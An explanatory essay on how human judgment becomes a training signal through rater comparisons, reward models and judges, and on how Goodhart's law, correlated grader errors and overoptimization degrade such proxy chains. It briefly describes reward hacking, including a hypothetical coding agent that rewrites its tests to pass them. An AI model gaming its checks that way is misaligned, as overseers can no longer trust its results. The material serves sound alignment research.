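# Proxy chains and Goodhart's law in automated AI training pipelines

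## How human judgment becomes a training signal

In AI training, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Developers need proxies because training needs a numerical score, and nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is. So people rate samples of a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to raise the score the second model gives it. This forms a proxy chain, in which the second model's scores stand in for human ratings, which stand in for what people want.

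The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated it in a 1975 article on monetary policy: a pattern that holds in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that spending in a country has for years moved in step with some measure of the money supply. If the central bank starts to steer by that measure, banks and borrowers change their behavior in response, and the old relation may no longer hold. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin's work on accountability. (Later writers have split the law into several variants, according to why the relation breaks.)

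Strathern's wording is a little too strong for AI training, where a proxy is often a fair guide at first. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the problems arise later, when training pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the proxy.

### An assistant that gives good advice

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that gives good advice. A user writes that a friend is opening a restaurant and asks whether to invest their savings in it. A good answer depends on how much the user can afford to lose and whether the friend can run a restaurant, but the user mentions neither. The best evidence of whether the advice was good would be how the user fares over the next few years.

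The human criterion is what the people responsible for the assistant would judge good if they had full information and time to reflect. Nobody observes it directly, so training relies on a proxy. The proxy needs to put answers in the right order, but the scores themselves can be off. Rating every answer too high by the same amount is harmless, for example, but ranking a flattering answer above a frank one is not. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order.

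The model being trained is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Suppose that early in training, the policy answers the restaurant question with warm encouragement half the time and with a frank account of the risk the other half. Training will change those proportions, and the discussion below covers what determines which answer becomes more common.

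### From guidelines to comparisons

The developer can first write down its idea of good advice as a set of guidelines. For the advice assistant, these might require it to be accurate about risk and to leave the decision to the user. Large developers publish their guidelines. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as "our formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution.

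InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later inherited, is a clear example of how such a text turns into data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and gave them written instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. The contractors first wrote example answers, which made up most of a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these. Without this step, a language model tends to continue a question with more questions. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. And as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from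 Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

In the comparison stage, raters use the guidelines to compare a batch of answers, and their choices become a list of pairs in which one answer beat the other. The list leaves out the raters' reasons. It also shows little of their disagreement, because although the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, most comparisons were labeled by just one contractor to save money. The contractors also had to guess what the customer who wrote each prompt wanted. A rater comparing an encouraging answer about the restaurant with a frank one has the same difficulty, because the rater can't see the user's bank balance or find out what happened to the money.

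Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their data reflected the judgment of the contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases, and indirectly of the customers whose prompts they used. The researchers had the contractors put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that these were what they really cared about.

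### The reward model

Training produces far more answers than people can rank. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Usually it is a language model with its last layer replaced. Training adjusts it until the gap between two scores predicts which answer the rater chose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

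In the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. If A scores 1 point higher, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time, and if A scores 2.2 points higher, about 90%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model learns from the pairs to score any answer, including answers unlike any the raters saw. In InstructGPT, it predicted contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy when it had trained on their rankings and 69.6% when it had not. One contractor's choice predicted another's about as well. These figures are averages over ordinary answers, so they give little information about the unusual answers that later training may push a model toward.

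One flaw in InstructGPT probably passed through all of these stages. When the finished model was given a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it produced a list of factors and a statement that nobody could accurately predict the result, though the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instruction to reward epistemic humility caused this. Contractors may have favored hedged answers, and the reward model may then have learned to score hedging highly. The instruction was reasonable, and the flaw could have arisen without any contractor making an obvious mistake.

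A reward model is one of several kinds of scorer. Another is a judge, a language model that a developer prompts or trains to grade outputs, often against a written rubric. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The items range from a hard rule that the response include exactly five artifacts to a softer principle about engaging language. A rubric for the restaurant question might include an item on whether the answer mentions that the user could lose everything. Developers can use a judge's grades for training as well as for testing.

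A verifier accepts or rejects an output or a piece of data. It can be a model, but the clearest examples are programs that run tests on code or compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution. A verifier can check little in a piece of advice. For example, it could check the arithmetic of a loan repayment, but not whether the user should take out the loan.

### Reinforcement learning and the distance it covers

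In the next stage, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This form of reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a name that can mislead because the humans have finished their work by this point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels for this stage, and raters' judgment entered only through the reward model.

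Without a constraint, the algorithm may reach a point where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. The usual precaution is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since the starting point, averaged over the answers the new policy gives.

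Take the restaurant question, and treat "encouraging" and "frank" as the only two possible answers. The policy started at 50% each. If training moves it to 90% encouraging and 10% frank, the KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The measure would be zero if the policy had not changed. If the encouraging answer had started at 1% instead, a move to 90% would give about 3.8, ten times as much. The measure is highest when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave, and those are also the answers on which the reward model has the least training data.

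The algorithm then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developer sets. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reward model scores the encouraging one 2.2 points higher because raters would choose it nine times in ten. If β is 1, the best policy gives the encouraging answer 90% of the time, matching the raters' preference. If the developer halves β, that rises to about 99%. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but users now almost never get the answer that one rater in ten preferred. Optimization pressure is the general term for how strongly a process favors high scores, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is a common way to measure it.

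A developer can also optimize for the reward model's score without further training. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The original policy writes an encouraging answer half the time, and the reward model always scores those answers higher, so with n = 4 the user sees an encouraging answer about 94% of the time (1 − 1/2⁴).

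### The release decision

Someone has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to release. Part of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. A benchmark for the advice assistant might contain several hundred questions about money, with notes by financial advisers on what a good answer covers.

The final evaluation of InstructGPT used both human ratings and public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate answers to prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 model it was trained from 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning had also made the model worse at some reading-comprehension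 and translation tasks, which showed up on the benchmarks but not in the ratings. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by changing the training.

Because a check of this kind bypasses the reward model, it can catch errors that the reward model introduced, but not errors that the raters share. If people who read about the restaurant tend to like encouragement, they will like it in the final test too. Whoever decides on the release then reduces a handful of such results to a yes or a no.

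### Inner loop and outer loop

These stages form two loops that run at different speeds. The inner loop is the cycle of generating outputs or candidate methods, scoring them, and using the scores to update the model or select among the candidates. The outer loop is the slower process of deciding which goals, tests, data and methods the inner loop uses, and whether to release the result. For the advice assistant, writing the guidelines and approving the release belong to the outer loop, and nearly everything between them belongs to the inner loop. "Inner loop" is unrelated to "inner alignment", which concerns what goals a trained model ends up with.

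In 2022, people did much of the inner loop's work. The table compares InstructGPT with practice in 2026. The descriptions of 2026 practice come from Lambert, Anthropic's account of Claude's constitution, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop that included staff of leading AI companies.

| Step in the inner loop | InstructGPT, 2022 | Leading developers, 2026 |
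|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | Contractors wrote the first prompts; customers supplied most of the later ones | Models write many new prompts and build practice environments; people still write some, especially hard ones |
| Writing example answers | Mostly contractors | Mostly models, with people on some of the hardest problems |
| Comparing answers | Contractors | Both; Claude, for one, ranks possible responses using its constitution |
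| Scoring during training | A reward model trained on contractors' rankings | Reward models, judges with rubrics, and verifiers |
| Filtering data | Simple rules, such as a cap of 200 prompts per customer | Models, at very large scale |
| Scoring test answers | Contractors, plus automatic scoring on benchmarks | Largely judges, on benchmarks that people still create |

Cost explains much of the change. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Speed also matters. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone.

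The row on comparisons is the least certain because developers do not publish how much of their preference data comes from humans and how much from models. According to Lambert, the leading developers still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

The line between the inner and outer loops can also move. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing code for an experiment or generating a dataset, and scientific tasks, such as choosing which ideas to pursue and designing benchmarks. In mid-2025, AI systems helped most with engineering, which is mostly inner-loop work. Several scientific tasks belong to the outer loop, where someone still has to decide what counts as good advice.

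## What a proxy chain is and what each added link can lose

Several rows of that table show one stand-in taking over from another, such as a judge doing what contractors used to do. To work out what such a replacement costs, it helps to write the whole sequence as a chain:

H → P₁ → P₂ → … → Pₖ

H is the score an answer would get under the human criterion, if anyone could observe it. Each P is a proxy that the developer builds from the one before it or checks against it, and the optimizer uses only the last one, Pₖ. Each arrow is a link, so this chain has k links. InstructGPT's chain had two, one from H to the contractors' choices (P₁) and one from those choices to the reward model's scores (P₂). If a developer tunes a judge to match contractors' choices and then trains the reward model on the judge's verdicts, the chain has three. Wang and colleagues likewise say of AI feedback in general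 that the training target becomes a compressed version of another model's interpretation of human values.

The number of links in a chain depends partly on how finely one describes the process. Counting InstructGPT's written guidelines as a separate proxy, for example, would give three links. The length of a chain therefore means little unless one also knows how good each link is.

### Link quality, pressure and misgeneralization

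A natural measure of a link's quality is the correlation between the two scores it connects, but that correlation may hold only for the set of cases it was measured on. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this limit into its definition of a proxy, which is a score that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a particular "base policy" produces. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed, which is reasonable because the two go together in ordinary human driving. The correlation broke down when a policy trained on speed alone learned to park cars on the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited, and the result on commute time was about 25 times worse than under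 ordinary driving.

Optimization pressure depends on the search, not on the chain. A developer can use the same reward model to pick the best of four answers or the best of ten thousand. More pressure usually makes the search more likely to find a proxy's errors, but a policy's distance from its starting point does not determine how much harm results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with three equally likely answers, all worthless, and a proxy that wrongly scores the second one 1 and the others 0. If the policy shifts to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, it has moved a fair distance (a KL divergence of 0.28), but the proxy's average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. If it shifts instead to 33%, 40% and 27%, it has barely moved (0.013), but the average overestimate rises to 0.40.

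Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a correct signal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish it from misspecification, in which the training objective itself differs from what the developer intended. In one of their examples, a vision model trained to recognize insects in natural photographs learns to associate them with foliage, and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. The advice assistant could fail in a similar way even if H itself scored every training answer. If all the training questions about money involved risky ventures, the policy might learn to discourage people from putting money into anything, and later warn a user against an insured savings account. A better proxy would not prevent this, because every training score was already correct, but more varied questions might.

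Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the terms closely related to reward hacking, and the two can produce similar behavior. They overlap when the reward model misgeneralizes, which Maier and colleagues point out can happen since it is also a trained model. The policy then receives a wrong score because of a fault in one link of the chain.

### When correlations multiply

The simplest case rests on two assumptions. Each proxy depends on H only through the proxy before it, and all the scores are jointly Gaussian, which means that each follows a bell curve and that any relation between them is a straight line plus noise. Put every score on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first link has correlation a and the second has correlation b, then

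P₁ = a·H + √(1 − a²)·E₁

P₂ = b·P₁ + √(1 − b²)·E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are noise terms, independent of H and of each other. Substituting the first line into the second gives P₂ = ab·H plus noise, so the correlation between H and P₂ is ab. Each further link multiplies the result by its own correlation. Four links of 0.9 leave 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A chain with a single link of 0.6 does worse than that, which is why length alone can't rank two chains.

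Suppose the policy writes 100 answers to the restaurant question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer could score answers by H, the chosen answer would be that far above average on H. Selecting by the last of four proxies gives an answer 2.51 standard deviations above average on that proxy, but only 0.66 times as much, or about 1.65, on H. Selecting by H itself would achieve the same result with 12 or 13 answers.

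The table follows a chain of 0.9 links as it grows. The next two subsections explain its third and fourth columns.

| Links of 0.9 | Correlation with H under both assumptions | Lowest correlation possible without independence | Information about H, in bits | Gain in H from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
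| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.41 | 1.65 |

### Dropping the assumptions

Real graders violate the first assumption. A reward model learns from ratings, but it also takes the answer as input, so its errors can depend on features of the answer that the raters missed. Suppose H rewards accuracy and frankness, the raters notice only accuracy, and the reward model has learned to reward accuracy and warmth. If warmer answers tend to be less frank, the reward model's error is negatively correlated with the frankness that the raters missed. The reward model may then hardly agree with H, even though the ratings agree reasonably well with both.

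The essay *when is correlation transitive* proves exact limits for this situation. With link correlations a and b, the correlation between H and P₂ must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This follows from splitting both H and P₂ into a part that tracks P₁ and a remainder. The tracking parts contribute ab to the correlation. The remainders can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so the most they can add or subtract is the square root. In the example above, if both links are 0.7, accuracy contributes 0.49 and the conflict between frankness and warmth can subtract 0.51, leaving −0.02. Two links of 0.7 therefore don't guarantee a positive correlation. Two links of 0.9 guarantee at least 0.62. At the other extreme, two equal links can give a correlation of 1 if the reward model restores exactly what the raters missed.

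Longer chains are easier to analyze if we treat each correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 1 corresponds to 0°, 0.9 to about 26°, and 0 to 90°. *Correlation Angles and Inner Products* (Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass, 2011) proves that these angles behave like distances, so the angle between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles along it. For four links of 0.9, that sum is about 103°, so the correlation between the two ends can be as low as −0.23. A chain of four equal links guarantees a positive correlation only if each link is above about 0.92.

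How much this worst case matters depends on the strength of the links. Cook (2019) notes in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that when both angles are small, the product is close to the right answer however the errors combine. Two links of 0.99 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.96 across the chain. For weaker links, the product is still a fair guess if nothing is known about the errors, because *When is correlation transitive* also proves that ab is the average result when the three variables point in random directions. Developers usually know something about the errors, though. Raters, judges and reward models all respond to the same answers, and they may share a weakness for confident prose or a friendly tone. A developer who knows this about a chain has reason to estimate above or below the product, depending on whether the later graders repeat, cancel or worsen the earlier mistakes.

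The second assumption, that the scores are jointly Gaussian, hides a different danger. Under it, the developer always keeps 66% of the apparent gain, however many answers the policy writes, so selection never backfires. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that does without this assumption. With both gains in standard deviations and r for the correlation between H and the last proxy,

gain in H ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

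Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It resembles the KL divergence but penalizes far more heavily any answer that has become many times more probable. For the chain with r = 0.66, if we assume only that the last proxy's own scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of four answers guarantees a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in H, compared with the 0.68 that the Gaussian model predicts. With ten or more answers, the guaranteed gain is below zero. Choosing the best of 100 may still bring the full 1.65 that the Gaussian model predicts, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement. Whether heavy selection does harm depends on how the proxy behaves among its highest-scoring answers, which the next section covers.

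### What later links cannot add

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, covers chains with any kind of distribution. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If P₂ depends on H only through P₁, then

I(H; P₂) ≤ I(H; P₁)

where I(H; P₂) is the mutual information between H and P₂. In the Gaussian case, the mutual information is −½·log₂(1 − r²) bits. One link of 0.9 carries 1.20 bits about H, and four carry 0.41. So a chain that keeps nearly three-quarters of the first link's correlation keeps only about a third of its information.

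The inequality holds for every way of processing P₁, including rescaling, filtering, summarizing, and passing it to a much larger model. Suppose a developer has only a spreadsheet of ratings and wants to know which answers served users well. If the raters did not react to a flaw in an answer, the developer cannot find that flaw by analyzing the spreadsheet.

The inequality leaves two kinds of improvement open. First, a later link can put the same information into a more useful form, and so correlate more strongly with H without adding any information about it. Suppose the best answers to a question run to about 200 words, and much shorter and much longer ones are equally bad. The word count then has almost no correlation with quality. A second score, equal to how close the word count is to 200, correlates strongly with quality, although it is computed from the word count alone. This can't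 happen in the Gaussian case, where every relation is a straight line.

The second is new evidence. A developer might follow up with users a year later, or run the code that a model wrote. A judge can also use its own knowledge. If it has learned from its training data how often new restaurants close, its verdict on the restaurant advice may reflect a risk that the raters overlooked. In that case P₂ no longer depends on H only through P₁, and the inequality does not apply. The same exception made the worst case possible, because a grader that reads the answer for itself can add to the earlier proxy's errors as well as correct them.

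### When a longer chain is better

It is tempting to conclude that every extra link makes a chain worse. Averaging gives a counterexample. Suppose that a single rating of an answer correlates 0.6 with H. Such a rating equals H plus an error whose variance, v, is 1.78 times that of H. If nine people rate the same answer and their errors are independent of H and of one another, averaging cuts the error variance to a ninth. The correlation of the mean with H is

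1/√(1 + v/9) ≈ 0.91

A reward model whose scores correlate 0.9 with that mean adds another link. If the reward model's own errors are independent of everything else, its scores correlate 0.82 with H. That is much higher than the single rating's correlation with H, and it would remain higher as long as the reward model's correlation with the mean was above about 0.66. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the reward model's scores contain less information about H than the nine ratings do together, but more than any one of them does.

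Developers seldom pay for nine ratings of the same answer, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one. A reward model can still average out some rater errors, because it fits many ratings of similar answers at once, and one rater's slip on one answer tends not to recur on the next. In the example, the reward model's scores would correlate 0.49 with a new person's rating, compared with only 0.36 between two people's ratings. It is less clear how much this averaging helps in practice. InstructGPT's reward model predicted contractors' choices only about as well as a fellow contractor did, so its results show no sign of an advantage over a single rater.

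The example's weak point is its assumption that the raters' errors are independent. If all nine raters enjoy encouragement, their average is as biased toward it as a single rating, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from rater to rater.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much of their error language-model judges share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On average, the errors of two judges correlated at 0.39. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges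 with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

A standard formula from survey sampling converts such a correlation into an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with average correlation φ, their average is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For Kohli's panel this comes to 2.18. However many similar judges one adds, the number cannot rise above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Part of the overlap may come from the choice of items, since a third of them were ones on which people disagreed a lot, and there a judge's "error" can be a defensible minority view. But shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items more finely.

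If the errors in the restaurant example correlated at 0.39, the mean of nine ratings would correlate 0.74 with H instead of 0.91. Even with an unlimited number of ratings, the correlation would not exceed 0.77.

More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models were far less accurate, but their errors correlated at only 0.20. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

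The effective number measures independence, not accuracy, so a developer should not simply maximize it. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five smaller ones, the panel's effective number was 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

The cause of the overlap is still uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of grader. Its possible explanations include similar training, overly literal reading of the rubric, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. In the last case, the rubric would be partly at fault, and replacing the judges would not fix it.

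Shared errors are also hard to detect from a panel's ratings alone, because they make the raters agree more. In the restaurant example, two raters with independent errors give ratings that correlate at 0.36. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the ratings correlate at 0.61. The second group would look more reliable, although its average is a worse guide to H.

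## What happens when a proxy is optimized hard

Heavy selection can do harm in real training, whereas in the last section's Gaussian chain it only wasted effort. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways that optimization breaks the relation between a proxy and a goal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### The four variants

Regressional Goodhart, the loss already seen in the Gaussian chain, affects every inexact proxy. When a reward model picks the best of 100 answers to the restaurant question, it selects partly for errors that raise the score, so the winning answer's score probably overstates how good it is.

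In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

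Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be long and good, but length itself does not improve quality. A reward model may still learn to reward length because it correlates with quality in the data. Padding an answer then raises its score without changing its quality.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In a training pipeline, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

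### The overoptimization curve

Measuring when optimization starts to do harm requires a trusted score for every answer at every stage, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

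The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is the benefit per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how quickly that benefit shrinks. For best-of-n with n candidates, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

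If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 candidates. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 candidates, the gain falls to 0.75, about the same as with six candidates. At d = 4, which takes about 24 million, the gain is zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example above, halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

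Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so the same KL distance can correspond to different amounts of optimization. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than KL divergence.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, at least in the Gaussian case, where more selection never does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on.

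Their experiment covers only the link from the labels to the reward model. In a real pipeline, the labels are also a proxy for H, and errors in that earlier link add a second source of overoptimization that the curves don't show.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on a summarization task, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. They found the same rise and fall in the gold score. With loose KL limits, the models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, though a quadratic in d fit about equally well. One method showed little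 or no decline when applied to the largest model.

### What more human data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

If K is much smaller than log M, further optimization would bring more improvement. If K is much larger, the data don't support the extra optimization, and it may do harm.

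The proof uses a simple model. Each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A comparison reveals which of two answers is better, and the policy picks an answer after seeing all the comparisons. (The full model also lets each prompt rule out some of the answers, which changes only a constant inside the logarithm.)

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality on how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For a bell curve, it gives

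gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The choice of t that makes the right-hand side smallest is √(2K)/σ, and the limit is then σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about answers outside this set, so picking one of them gives average quality. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A developer can get close to this limit by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair and picking the winner. Taking the square root of the number of answers halves the logarithm, so for large M the gain is below the limit by a factor of about 1.4.

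The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by about 1.4, and going from a million to a billion multiplies it by about 1.2. Each thousandfold increase in data also raises the useful KL budget by log 1,000, or 6.9, which for best-of-n means choosing from a thousand times as many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M itself for 57.1%. The returns clearly diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mostly from the two larger proxies.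 Because they raised M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

### Whether a model's labels count

The proof shows that labels made by a model do not count toward M, the number of human comparisons, when everything the model knows about quality comes from comparisons already counted. Suppose a developer trains a judge on 10,000 human comparisons, starting from a model with no other knowledge, and has it label 10 million more pairs. By the data processing inequality, the new labels add no information about quality to the original 10,000, so M is still 10,000.

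A real judge also has knowledge of its own and may detect a mistake about loan repayments in an answer that no rater saw, in which case the counting argument fails. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, for example, a model produced all 300,000 labels, and they all counted because that model's scores were the truth by definition.

Most judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge's scores correlate r with H, in the Gaussian setting of the last section. With enough of its labels, a developer can find the answers that the judge scores highest, but only a share r of that gain carries over to H. Compare 10,000 perfect human labels with 10 million labels from the judge. If both follow the square-root law, the judge's labels are the better buy only if r exceeds

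√(log 10,000 / log 10,000,000) ≈ 0.76

With a million labels from the judge, which brings the ratio of judge labels to human labels closer to the price gap that Lambert reports, r would have to exceed 0.82. Human labels are imperfect too, which lowers the r required. If they correlate 0.9 with H, r would have to exceed 0.68 in the first case and 0.73 with a million judge labels.

Random mistakes matter less than systematic ones. Aouad and colleagues proved that the law also holds for noisy labels, and its shape persisted in experiments where about a third of the labels were wrong. But a judge's consistent preference for a certain kind of answer doesn't average out, however many labels the developer buys. So the inference is too strong. A model's labels are useful to the extent that the model has information about H that the human labels don't contain, and its systematic errors limit how useful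 they can be.

### Rare but large errors

These calculations assume bell curves, in which very large errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that a grader scores every answer exactly right, except for one in a thousand that triggers a bug and scores 10 standard deviations above the mean regardless of quality. The grader's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with H. The table compares this grader with the chain of four 0.9 links, whose last proxy has a correlation of only 0.66 with H.

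| Candidates | Gain in H, grader with the bug | Gain in H, four-link chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 2.53 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten answers trigger the bug, and one of them wins with only average quality. The grader with the higher correlation works better for light selection but is useless for heavy selection.

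The bug is a crude version of a heavy tail. Errors in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, become rarer at least exponentially as they get larger, while errors in a heavy-tailed one become rarer more slowly. Under a power law, for example, an error ten times as large might be only a thousand times as rare.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy as the goal plus an independent error. It proves that the tail of the error's distribution can determine whether hard optimization is useless or harmful. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving as selection on the proxy gets stricter. If the goal has a maximum and the error is exponential, the goal improves and then levels off, so further selection is useless. If the error follows a power law, the goal improves and then falls back to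 where it started.

When quality and error both follow bell curves, an extreme score usually comes from a good answer with a moderately lucky error. If the errors follow a power law instead, it usually comes from a single enormous error, and the answer can be of any quality. Extreme scores mostly reflect real quality when quality has a heavier tail than the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for a bounded goal with power-law errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting less than the top half can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

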